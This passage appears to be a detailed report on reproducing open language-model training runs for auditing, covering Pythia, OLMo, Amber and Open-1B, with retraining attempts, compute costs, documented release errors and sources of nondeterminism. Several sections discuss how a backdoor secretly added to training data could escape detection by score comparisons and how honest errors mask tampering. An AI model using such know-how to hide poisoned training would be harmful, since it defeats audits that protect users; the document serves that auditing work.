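AMD trained its model on 1.3 trillion tokens from version 1.7 of Dolma. It says this was less than half of what Ai2 used for OLMo-1B, which implies that Ai2 used more than 2.6 trillion. AMD also released scripts that extract the exact subset of Dolma it used, so an outsider could try to retrain AMD's model.

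AMD's base model averaged 48.77 per cent on standard reasoning benchmarks, slightly below the 49.3 per cent of the updated OLMo-1B that Ai2 released in July 2024. AMD reports that its model had a higher average than every other model in the comparison, including the first OLMo-1B. AMD ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it used public testing software that EleutherAI maintains.

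AMD's model and the July OLMo-1B differ more on individual tests than in their averages. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, AMD's model beat the next best model by 6.36 percentage points, so it beat the July OLMo-1B by at least that much. Its average was still slightly lower, so it must have done worse on other tests.

AMD OLMo is an adapted retraining because AMD changed the amount of training and the selection of text. A shorter run normally also means a different learning-rate schedule, since developers usually fit the schedule to the planned length. AMD then added post-training, which Ai2 had not done for OLMo-1B, so there are no Ai2 versions to compare with AMD's assistant versions.

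AMD, which had no part in the original project, used the published recipe to train a comparable model with less than half the training. This is good news for anyone who wants to build on OLMo, but it is much less useful to an auditor. If somebody had secretly added text to Ai2's run to create a backdoor, AMD's model would not have it, but both models would still average about 49 per cent, so comparing their scores would not reveal the backdoor.

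### New recipes on public data

Other projects reuse even less of the original recipes. In open-sci-ref, the non-profit LAION and its partners trained base models with 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters for other developers to compare their own models against. *open-sci-ref 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reports training on eight public datasets, with up to 1 trillion tokens per model.

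One of the datasets was the Pile. The models trained on it used the same tokenizer as Pythia's, and many of them trained on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia's did. But the group adapted its architecture from Meta's Llama, used different training software and chose its own learning-rate schedule and batch size. These models therefore count as adapted retrainings of Pythia only in a very loose sense.

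Nezhurina and colleagues, the open-sci-ref group, compared their training method with an earlier one from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one on each of two web datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu. The open-sci-ref group first adjusted its settings until its own models matched the scores of these two. It then switched to another learning-rate schedule and adjusted the settings again until the results were at least as good. With 300 billion tokens of C4, its model averaged 54.8 per cent on eight tests, against 50.6 per cent for Hugging Face's model. With FineWeb-Edu, its model averaged 54.9 per cent against 54.1 per cent, but Hugging Face's model did better on three of the eight tests.

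That was a sensible way to check that the method was sound. The group reached similar average scores with its own architecture, fewer tokens and settings tuned for the purpose, which also shows why matching scores are weak evidence of reproduction. An auditor who adjusts a rerun until its scores match the original's has shown only that those scores are achievable.

Researchers have also trained much smaller relatives of Pythia. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes a set called Parc-Pythia, which consists of 160-million-parameter models trained with six seeds for 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens. That is roughly 2 billion tokens per model, less than 1 per cent of Pythia's total. These models were useful for studying how language models develop early in training, but they cannot be used to confirm anything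 about a finished Pythia model.

### The record so far

The original teams have repeated their own work more faithfully than anyone else. EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia suite after it found inconsistencies between the first runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who included two of Pythia's developers, retrained the smaller sizes with new seeds. Ai2 ran the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training three times. The table lists these alongside the other attempts.

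| Attempt | Who ran it | What they trained | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version of Pythia | original team | the whole suite, with errors corrected | adapted retraining |
| *PolyPythias* | original team and others | five sizes up to 410M, nine new seeds each | same recipe, new seeds |
| OLMo 2 1B, last stage | original team | 50B tokens, three seeds | same recipe, new seeds |
| Tang and colleagues, GPT-NeoX 1.0 | mixed | Pythia-160M, original seed and data order | not exact; equivalence not established |
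| Tang and colleagues, newer GPT-NeoX | mixed | the same, with a different learning-rate schedule | adapted retraining, by accident |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | outside | first 210B tokens of OLMo 2 1B, 1.8% altered | adapted retraining |
| Banaei and colleagues | outside | last 50B tokens of OLMo 2 1B, 0.135% replaced | adapted retraining of one stage |
| AMD | outside | OLMo-1B design, 1.3T tokens | adapted retraining |
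| Parc-Pythia | probably outside | 160M, six seeds, about 2B tokens | adapted retraining |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | outside | 130M–1.7B, own recipe, eight datasets | new models; loosely adapted where they used the Pile |
| BaruchG | outside | instructions for Pythia-160M | no published result |
| Lab mentioned in Pythia's README | unnamed | unknown | unknown |

No outside group is known to have produced an exact or equivalent reproduction of any Pythia model, or of any OLMo model up to OLMo 2, regardless of size. The evidence reviewed here does not establish whether anyone has rerun BLOOM, Amber, K2 or Olmo 3.

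The lack of a known rerun doesn't prove that nobody has done one. A company might retrain a model to test a new cluster and not publish the results, or a student might do it to learn the software and mention it only in a GitHub comment. People also have little reason to write up a rerun that went as expected, so successful reproductions may be the least likely to be published.

### What a rerun costs

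The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of arithmetic operations. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. To predict the next token, the software multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as many, or four. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, but it is good enough for comparing models.

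At about 6 operations per parameter per token, training Pythia-410M on 300 billion tokens took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. Pythia-12B has about 29 times as many parameters and was trained on the same text, so it needed about 2 × 10²².

Bordt and Pawelczyk's run required about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations and took 15 days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which fit in one machine. The next table estimates how long other models would take at the same speed. The times are rough because speed depends on the software and the size of the model. Nobody would train the largest models on a single machine. For Olmo 3 32B, the table uses the 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining given in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report.

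| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on one machine with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.3T | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.3T | 7 × 10²⁰ | 6 days |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 0.3T | 5 × 10²¹ | 6 weeks |
| Pythia-12B | 12B | 0.3T | 2 × 10²² | 6 months |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.5B | 4T | 4 × 10²² | 10 months |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | 4T | 2 × 10²³ | 4 years |
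| BLOOM | 176B | 0.37T | 4 × 10²³ | 8 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32B | 5.5T | 1 × 10²⁴ | 23 years |

These figures largely explain which models outside groups have retrained, and how much of each. A university group with one such machine can retrain Pythia-160M over a weekend. The same group could not finish OLMo 2 1B within an ordinary project, which helps to explain why Bordt and Pawelczyk stopped after 5 per cent of the training and Banaei and colleagues reran only the last stage. The newest small models take no less computation to check, because developers now train them on far more text. OLMo 2 1B needed more computation than Pythia-12B, though it has an eighth of the parameters.

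The computation required is only part of the explanation. AMD used roughly 9 × 10²¹ operations to train its model, and Nezhurina and colleagues used about 10²² for each of their longest runs. Either amount is well above what a complete rerun of Pythia-2.8B would have needed. But AMD wanted to demonstrate its chips, and Nezhurina's group wanted to compare datasets, whereas a successful rerun would have produced a model that anyone can already download.

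Retraining a model is worth paying for mainly when somebody doubts the original run, and few people have had a reason to doubt Pythia or OLMo. An auditor hired to check a model would have one, and retraining the smallest models is already cheap. Retraining Pythia-410M with its original seed and data order would take one machine about a week.

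## Do the published records match the models?

An auditor who spends a week retraining Pythia-410M needs the published settings, data and labels to be the ones EleutherAI used. These records have been wrong for several Pythia models at some point. The errors are unusually well documented, partly because so many researchers have used the models and partly because EleutherAI has published corrections.

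### The first Pythia suite and its replacement

EleutherAI released a preliminary version of Pythia, which it now calls v0, before finishing the project. It wanted models that differed in little besides size, but the training settings also varied. Biderman and colleagues report that the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches of 4 million tokens, while the others used 2 million. The team learned only during training that a single batch size would suit every model.

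The learning-rate schedules differed too. By the end of training, the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and to zero in the two largest. If we ignore the short warm-up, a smooth fall to a tenth averages about 55 per cent of the peak and a fall to zero averages 50 per cent, so the two largest models' average learning rate was about 9 per cent lower relative to its peak. Tang and colleagues later found a smaller gap, 6 per cent, between two versions of the training software.

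EleutherAI retrained all 16 models with uniform settings, which took roughly 9 × 10²² operations, four times as many as training Pythia-12B alone. It also added the early checkpoints and switched to Flash Attention, a faster way of doing one of the model's main calculations. On 31 March 2023 it moved the old models, v0, to addresses ending in "v0" and put the new ones, v1, at the original addresses, so anyone who downloaded "Pythia-160M" in early March and again in April got two different models.

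In the paper, Biderman and colleagues call the difference in schedules a "minor inconsistency". EleutherAI is blunter in the README copy on Ecosyste.ms: "We made a mistake". The team reran all the paper's experiments on the new models, and says in EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model card that retraining had no impact on benchmark performance. This is reassuring for researchers who had used v0, but it also means an auditor could not use benchmark scores to determine which of the two recipes produced a model.

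The step labels on some v0 checkpoints are also misleading. The three affected sizes used batches twice as large, so they needed only 71,500 steps to process the same text. EleutherAI doubled the step numbers in these models' checkpoint labels so that "step1000" means the same amount of text for every model. For the 1.4-billion-parameter v0 model, "step1000" is actually step 500. This makes models easier to compare, but an auditor who replayed 1,000 steps from that checkpoint would overshoot the next one by 500 steps.

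Two other problems appear in the README. In January 2023, EleutherAI discovered that a typo had made one model smaller than intended, and replaced the model. It announced the replacement along with new names for the whole suite, based on a fuller count of parameters (the old 19M became 70M, and the old 13B became 12B). The team may well have noticed the typo while recounting, though it does not say so. Appendix B of the paper, which lists corrections, covers the renaming but not the typo. Anyone could have found the size error by counting the parameters in the model file.

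The other problem concerned the number format used to train the 1-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI trained the rest of the suite partly in fp16, a 16-bit format. With fp16, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss jumped late in training, and the team could not fix the problem, so it switched that model to bf16. Bf16 also uses 16 bits but covers a much wider range of sizes with fewer significant digits. A rerun in the wrong format would round differently at almost every step. EleutherAI names only the version trained on the standard Pile as the exception, which suggests that the deduplicated version used fp16. At least one user has asked which format the deduplicated models used.

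### Different starting weights in the largest models

An initialization rule determines how widely a model's random starting weights are spread. Biderman and colleagues describe one rule for the whole Pythia suite. A GitHub user, mqyqlx, later opened issue 135 on Pythia's page, titled "Inconsistent init methods of pythia-6.9b model". The issue was still open about a year later, according to the copy of the list in Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*.

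A web note from August 2026, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, attributes the discrepancy to a value missing from the configuration files of both the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, which left them with a different initialization from the smaller ones. The note is unsigned, and issue 135 mentions only the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so the claim about the 12-billion one needs checking. An auditor could check it without training a model, by opening the two configuration files and measuring the spread of the weights in the step-0 checkpoints. EleutherAI added those checkpoints in v1 partly so that users could easily get the starting weights.

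If the note is right, an auditor who rebuilt the largest models from the paper's description would start from the wrong weights and could not reproduce the released ones. The auditor would do better to follow the configuration files, including their omission. The error also matters to researchers who compare model sizes, because a difference between the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models could come partly from how their weights were initialized.

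A separate problem affects Hugging Face's software, which most people use to load Pythia. In the forum post *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, jacobpfau warned that the software initializes a new model very differently from EleutherAI's code. The released weights load normally, but someone who uses the software to create and train a new Pythia-70M is not repeating EleutherAI's run.

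Not every oddity is an error. Another user reported that the step-0 and step-1 checkpoints were identical for every Pythia model, which looks like a copying mistake. But the learning rate rises from a very low value at the start of training, and if it is exactly zero at the first step, then

w(1) = w(0) − 0 · u(0) = w(0),

and the weights should not change. An auditor could confirm this explanation from the learning rates in the training log.

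### Two models under the wrong names

In November 2023, EleutherAI announced two smaller Pythia models that researchers had asked for, with 14 million and 31 million parameters. It listed both as trained on the standard Pile and said it planned to train versions on the deduplicated Pile later.

The models at those addresses had in fact been trained on the deduplicated Pile. EleutherAI says on the current cards, *Pythia-14M* and *Pythia-31M*, that the addresses held these models until 27 February 2026, and apologises for the confusion. It has moved the old models to new addresses ending in "deduped" and replaced them with models trained on the standard Pile. If the wrong models were there from the announcement onwards, the error lasted almost 28 months.

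The mistake would have been hard to notice from the models' behaviour, even by running benchmarks on the wrong 14-million-parameter model. Both versions of the Pile contain much the same kinds of text, and Pythia models process the same number of tokens whichever version they train on. Because the deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, a model trained on it goes through the text about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues compared the two versions at larger model sizes and found no clear performance benefit from deduplication.

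Researchers repeated the wrong label in their papers. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024), a study of how weights change during training, says that the two smallest models in a series trained on the standard Pile and the rest on the deduplicated one. It reports that they behaved similarly despite the different data, but the data did not differ in this way, because the whole series had trained on deduplicated text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, published four months before the correction, also describes both models as trained on the Pile. It covers eight larger sizes too, so the wrong label probably does not affect its main findings. The error matters more for comparisons between seeds, because the *PolyPythias* collection groups the deduplicated 14-million-parameter model with nine that trained on the standard Pile.

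Even the correction was incomplete. A July 2026 copy of the card for the relocated model, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, still says that no version trained on the standard Pile exists, although EleutherAI had put one at the original address five months earlier. All these cards also say that every Pythia model trained on "the exact same data, in the exact same order". That can be true within the standard models or within the deduplicated ones, but not across both.

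EleutherAI has twice replaced the models at an existing Pythia address, in March 2023 and February 2026. It kept the old models available both times, so researchers can work out which ones they used. Because a name is not enough to identify a model, an auditor should record the model's hash and exact version when downloading it.

### Details that users had to ask for

Users found some gaps only when they tried to use the files. They reported missing checkpoints for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, including steps 4,000 and 32,000 of the larger one. EleutherAI has closed those reports.

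The exact form of the training text took longer to establish. Biderman and colleagues give the passage length as 2,048 tokens, but the stored passages have 2,049, and a user's question about the difference drew 15 comments. The model predicts the next token at each of 2,048 positions, and the extra token is needed to check the last prediction. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) cites that discussion and adds that the passages have no token marking where one document ends and the next begins. An auditor who prepared the Pile from scratch and inserted such markers, as many developers do, would shift all the later text and get different batches.

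The same paper says its researchers asked Pythia's developers whether they had trained on the Pile's validation set, the portion reserved for testing, and were told they had not. This is useful, but the evidence is a private exchange.

Documentation can also understate what is available. In the README, EleutherAI offers the optimizer values for the final step and asks users to email for those from other steps. According to the August 2026 note, many of the intermediate values are now online, though with inconsistent names and coverage. An auditor replaying a step should check the repositories before concluding the files do not exist.

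The note's writer also compared file hashes. EleutherAI says each model's default download exactly matches its step-143,000 checkpoint. For the deduplicated Pythia-70M, the hashes matched in one file format but not in the other. The weights may still be identical, because converting a file can change its hash without changing them. To check, an auditor would next load both files and compare the weights.

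### Skipped data and lost training state in Amber

LLM360's Amber had different problems, which its developers disclosed with the release. In *Towards Fully Transparent Open-Source LLMs*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) explain that they divided the training text into 360 chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens each. On four of the chunks, the loss became "not a number", the computer's code for an invalid result, and training could not continue. The team skipped these chunks and planned to use them later, but the same error occurred wherever in the run they tried them. They repeated the first four chunks instead to complete the schedule.

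Amber therefore never completed training on about 14 billion tokens of its published data, and trained twice on another 14 billion. An auditor who fed the 360 chunks to a new model in order would not repeat the original run. Anyone searching the data for the source of a behaviour would also need to know which four chunks to leave out, and Liu and colleagues do not identify them in their account of the problem.

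The team also failed to save Amber's optimizer states, so the optimizer's running averages started again from zero each time training resumed from a checkpoint. Liu and colleagues suspect this may have contributed to the invalid losses. An exact rerun would have to restart at the same points. Their paper's conclusion lists optimizer states among the released items, but that can be true only of CrystalCoder, the other model in the paper, because Amber's were never saved.

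The early checkpoints were less precise than the weights used in training, because the software kept the weights as 32-bit numbers but saved them in bf16. This rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4 per cent. The developers later fixed the problem, but they think the rounded checkpoints may have reduced the model's accuracy somewhat. A replay that started from one of these checkpoints might fail to reproduce the next one even if everyone had been honest.

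LLM360 built AmberSafe, the safety-tuned version of Amber, from checkpoint 355 rather than from the final model. An auditor who compared AmberSafe with the final Amber would therefore find differences that the safety training did not cause.

Pythia and Amber are too small a sample to show how common such errors are. OLMo and BLOOM may have as many, or fewer.

### How the errors came to light

| Error or discrepancy | Who noticed | How |
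|---|---|---|
| Pythia v0: different batch sizes | EleutherAI | experience during training |
| Pythia v0: different learning-rate schedules | EleutherAI | unknown |
| Pythia model smaller than intended | EleutherAI | possibly while recounting parameters |
| Pythia-1B: loss spike in fp16 | EleutherAI | during training |
| Pythia-6.9B: different initialization | a user | probably by reading the configuration |
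| Pythia: missing checkpoints | users | trying to get the files |
| Pythia-70M-deduped: files that should match | writer of the unsigned note | comparing hashes |
| Pythia 14M and 31M: wrong training data | unknown | unknown |
| GPT-NeoX: two learning-rate schedules | Tang and colleagues | retraining |
| Amber: skipped chunks | LLM360 | invalid losses during training |
| Amber: rounded checkpoints | LLM360 | unknown |

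Only one of these discoveries came from retraining a model. Most of the others needed little or no computation, so an auditor should read the configuration files, count the parameters and check the hashes before paying for a rerun.

### What a mismatch is worth as evidence

Honest mistakes make a mismatch much weaker evidence of tampering. Suppose that one release in 100 has been tampered with, and that an audit always finds a mismatch in such a release. If honest errors also cause a mismatch in a third of the other 99, then the chance that a mismatched release involves tampering is

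1 / (1 + 33) ≈ 3 per cent.

If honest errors caused a mismatch in only one untampered release in 1,000, the chance that a mismatch indicated tampering would be about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much that chance depends on the rate of honest error. Nobody has measured that rate, and Pythia's history gives no reason to think it is tiny.

An honest mistake usually has a specific, testable explanation, so an auditor can do more than count mismatches. If a rerun of Pythia-6.9B fails to match, the auditor can try the other initialization, and if the mismatch disappears, the discrepancy in the configuration explains it. But a dishonest developer could also make a change that looks like an oversight. A swap of training data, deliberate or accidental, could look the same from the outside as the 14- and 31-million-parameter models did, with correct sizes, ordinary scores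 and a wrong label.

For the same reason, a tidy record is not evidence that nobody tampered with the model. The record for those two models looked fine until February 2026. A release with no known errors may have had fewer people checking it.

Defenders of open releases can reply that openness allowed people to find these errors. That is clearly right about issue 135, because no outsider could have questioned the initialization of a model whose configuration and starting weights were secret. If a closed developer mislabels its training data, the public may never find out. On this view, Pythia's long list of corrections is a sign of how closely people have examined it, and should count in its favour.

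The reply is less convincing for errors the developers found themselves, such as the typo and the loss spikes. A closed developer can find those too, although it has less reason to announce them. Publishing training records also does not ensure that anyone checks them. Liu and colleagues found that Amber's checkpoints reproduce recently processed text much better than older text. If the small Pythia models show even a weak version of this effect, anyone with the two published data orders could have tested which version of the Pile the 14- and 31-million-parameter models had trained on. The wrong labels stayed up for more than two years, even though the models were small enough to run on a laptop.

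## Why does rerunning the same training code give different weights?

A rerun will usually produce different weights even if every published setting, label and data file is correct. The main cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it must round the result of almost every calculation. Once two runs round a result differently, they are no longer identical.

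### Rounding and the order of addition

On paper, the order in which we add numbers makes no difference. In a computer's standard 32-bit format it does:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Near 100 million, this format can store only every eighth whole number, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

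Every training step computes a vast number of long sums. The errors are usually far smaller than in this example, often only in the last digit, but an exact reproduction has to match every digit.

### Where the order changes during a training step

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of small units that work at the same time, then combines their partial results. Fast GPU programs, or kernels, often let each unit add its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The order in which the units finish depends on tiny timing differences, so it can change even when the same kernel runs twice on the same GPU. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, names these "atomic" additions as a common cause of differences between training runs.

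*DASH* (2026) measured the effect in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it, by repeating the same gradient calculation ten times. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged 0.00024 with ordinary kernels and was zero with kernels that add in a fixed order. *FoldAttention* (2026) found that ordinary attention kernels reproduced their results exactly for at most 8 per cent of the input shapes tested.

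The order of addition can also change when GPUs combine their work. Each GPU calculates gradients for its share of the batch, and the software adds these gradients together in an order that depends on the number of GPUs, the connections between them and the method the communication library uses. The rerun of Pythia-160M on 8 processors almost certainly grouped these sums differently from EleutherAI's run on 32.

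*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the researchers' company, Gensyn, built so that outsiders could repeat every training step exactly. When the researchers added gradient shares on one device, the result matched that of Nvidia's communication library to about one part in 100 billion, but not bit for bit.

Batch shape matters because the software may split a sum differently when it processes more or fewer inputs at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation in a finished model's answers to this. Batch shape is usually fixed during pretraining, but an auditor with smaller GPUs may have to process fewer passages at a time. Batch shape also matters in post-training methods that train the model on text it has just generated, because one different word changes the training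 data.

Different types of chip round differently even when they perform operations in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues give several examples. Some chips round once when calculating a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Dividing by 3 can also give a different last digit, because an ordinary processor divides, whereas Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/3.

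A software update can have the same effect by replacing a kernel or compiling the same code into different machine instructions. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single library upgrade can break exact repeatability. Some libraries also time several kernels and pick the fastest, so their choice can vary from one run to the next.

### What fixing the seed does

The random choices that the seed controls are a separate source of variation. They include the starting weights, the shuffling of the data and sometimes dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the model during training. Two runs with the same seed and set-up make the same random choices, but they can still round numbers differently.

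The same seed may give different random choices on a different set-up. Donaghy and colleagues note that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from one seed. Many data loaders also change the order of the text when the number of GPUs changes.

Gensyn's Open-1B avoids both problems. Its training software calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and fixes the data order for the whole run before dividing the text among machines. Without these measures, an auditor needs either the original number of GPUs or a saved copy of the data order, such as the one EleutherAI supplies for Pythia.

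### How a last-digit difference grows

If d(t) is the difference between two runs' weights after t steps, the rule for a training step gives

d(t+1) = d(t) − η(t) · [u₂(t) − u₁(t)],

where η(t) is the learning rate and u₁(t) and u₂(t) are the shifts that the optimizer calculates in each run. Slightly different weights lead to slightly different gradients and shifts, which can push the weights further apart. If the difference grew by 1 per cent a step, it would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. A rounding error of one part in ten million would be as large as the weights themselves after about 1,600 steps. Real growth is less regular, and the 1 per cent is only an illustration.

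The optimizer can also turn a tiny rounding error into a large one in a single step. In its first step, Adam divides each gradient by roughly the gradient's own size, so most weights move up or down by about the full learning rate. If rounding changes the sign of a gradient near zero, the corresponding weight moves up in one run and down in the other.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared three training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model with the same seed, code, settings and starting weights. Two ran on one machine and the third on another machine with the same type of GPU. The researchers had predicted a difference by step 10, and the runs already differed at step 1. The only weights still equal at that point belonged to small scaling operations in the model's last layers, which suggests that the difference arose in the first gradient calculation.

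They also compared finished models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Two models with the same seed started at exactly 1 and ended at 0.110, so they had lost most of their resemblance. Two models with different seeds ended at 0.0004.

Models with such different weights can still behave alike. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which studies an experimental training method, reports that the losses of seeded reruns differed by up to about 0.02, or about 2 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. In less stable set-ups, though, rounding could determine whether a run stalled.

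Removing most of the rounding differences does not make a run mostly reproducible. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021), who changed a single bit of one starting weight in otherwise repeatable training. Final performance varied about as much as with any other source of randomness.

### Software faults and faulty chips

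Some mismatches come from real errors. Zhou and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the technology company ByteDance, built OpGuard to find these errors by comparing two runs one operation at a time. It fixes the seeds, the data order, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine results, so any remaining mismatch is strong evidence of a real error.

In one case, two runs diverged because of a timing error in a kernel that had been in PyTorch, a widely used training library, for seven years. The faulty run's loss was identical to the correct run's at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. Engineers had spent five days looking for the cause. The bug reappeared in another run around step 1,535.

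OpGuard also identified 21 machines that silently produced wrong results after passing their manufacturers' health checks. So even with fully deterministic software, an honest developer could publish a run that nobody can repeat because one chip made an error. An auditor who found a mismatch would need to locate the first step that differed and check whether a small hardware error could explain it.

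### Repeating a run on the same hardware

Deterministic kernels add numbers in a fixed order, or in a way that makes the order irrelevant. A fixed order is slower because some units have to wait for others before adding their results, or store partial results for the GPU to add later. *FoldAttention* reports that the deterministic modes of two widely used attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, take 24 and 19 per cent longer than their normal modes, respectively. Attention is only part of a training step, so the whole step slows down by a smaller percentage.

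The kernel in *FoldAttention* avoids the waiting by using a sum whose result does not depend on the order of addition. With this kernel, the time for a full training step of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was within 0.5 per cent of the time with ordinary kernels. Gensyn uses a similar idea for one of the sums in Open-1B, adding whole numbers so that no rounding is needed.

Large developers already use deterministic training to find bugs. DeepSeek built deterministic kernels for both pretraining and post-training, and says the slowdown is minimal. Zhou and colleagues cite PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, as the extreme case, because resuming training from any checkpoint gave bitwise identical results. But outsiders cannot use this determinism to check either model, because DeepSeek withholds its training data and Google never released PaLM's weights.

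The strongest claim of reproducibility among open projects is for Levanter, the software that trained Marin. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) announced in *Levanter* that it was "bitwise deterministic", meaning the same configuration would always give the same results, even after an interruption. The developers still made this claim in the documentation in July 2026, but only for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The release text, which Safety CLI reposted, limits the claim further to the same code on the same hardware configuration. According to Stanford CRFM's *Scalable Training for Foundation Models with Named Tensors and JAX*, resuming training on a different number of host machines "breaks reproducibility for now".

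*Stanford's Marin foundation model*, from Google, appears to contradict that limit. It says the 8-billion-parameter Marin model stayed bit-for-bit reproducible across interruptions while the team moved it between TPU groups and hardware types. Both accounts could be true if each stretch of the run is repeatable on the hardware the team used for it. An auditor would then need the same types and numbers of TPUs and would have to switch between them at the same steps. According to Google, the team also changed hardware while training Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, from v5p TPUs to the older v4.

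Levanter's claim is plausible for a fixed set-up. But it comes from Levanter's developers and from Google, which makes the chips, and there is no known outside test of it.

### Repeating a run on different hardware

An auditor rarely has the developer's exact machines, so some researchers have tried to get identical results on different ones. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a library that carries out each mathematical operation in the same order on every supported chip. The paper's protocol for settling disputes about who ran a computation correctly depends on this library. In a test on a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, RepOps made training take around 60 per cent longer on an Nvidia A100.

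Gensyn then used RepOps to train Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. It published the pretraining data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The team had to limit every part of the calculation to what all the chips could do. For example, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. RepOps also fixes the order in which machines combine their gradients. On six machines, combining them this way took 3.5 times as long as Nvidia's usual method.

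The total overhead was much higher than the 60 per cent in *Verde*. Open-1B's software was 6.8 times slower than ordinary 16-bit PyTorch training on one machine with eight H100 processors, and 5.2 times slower on six such machines. The two papers' figures probably differ largely because Donaghy and colleagues compared Open-1B with highly optimised code on newer chips.

Those figures don't include the hashing that Gensyn did at every step so that others could check the run. With hashing, the speed on six machines fell from about 217,000 tokens a second to 169,000, compared with 1.14 million for ordinary PyTorch. At PyTorch's speed, training Open-1B on the 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days instead of almost 28.

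RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine when both used 16-bit arithmetic, so Gensyn trained Open-1B with 8-bit whole numbers in most of the large multiplications. By the end, the model's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit comparison run, roughly ten times the largest gap between reruns in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*. The slow software also limited how much text Gensyn could train on. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 31.9.

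In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) instead let GPUs add in different orders, but trained at a higher precision than they needed and rounded the intermediate results. Rounding usually removes the small differences. For example, if one GPU calculates 2.3001 and another 2.3002, both round to 2.

The method can fail near a rounding boundary. If the two GPUs calculate 2.4999 and 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. The original trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these close cases, and the auditor's software follows the log. An adaptive threshold determines which cases are close enough to log.

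Srivastava and colleagues report identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They say the method needs much less time and storage than cryptographic proofs of correct training. Such proofs take so much computation that they are easy to improve on, and an auditor can't learn from the comparison how much slower the method is than ordinary training.

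| Method | Model | What matched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-independent attention (*FoldAttention*) | Llama, 1B, in the speed test | weights after three runs of 2,000 steps | within 0.5% of an ordinary training step |
| Levanter on TPUs | Marin, 8B | results after interruptions, according to Google | — |
| RepOps (*Verde*) | Llama, about 1B | operations on different hardware | about 60% more time |
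| RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Open-1B, 1.61B | repeated steps after restarts | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower, without hashing |
| Higher precision with logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | ResNet-50, 23M; GPT-2, 117M | training on three types of GPU | less than cryptographic proofs |

Making a finished model deterministic also slows it down. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a system that was answering 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching to kernels whose results do not depend on batch size cut the whole system's throughput by 56 per cent.

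### The largest model trained twice

Large models with repeatable training steps are easier to find than large models that somebody has trained twice. Gensyn trained Open-1B in seven segments because of engineering problems. At each restart, it went back to an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps and confirmed that their hashes matched the original ones. This is good evidence that the software works on Gensyn's own cluster, but Donaghy and colleagues do not report a complete second run.

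*FoldAttention* trained a model from scratch three times and got identical weights each time. But each run covered only about 33 million tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of what Open-1B processed. Among language models of stated size, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 is therefore the largest known to have been trained twice to identical weights, though that training may have been fine-tuning, which continues from an existing model.

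Larger examples may well exist, especially inside companies that use deterministic training to find bugs.

### Which releases could support an exact rerun

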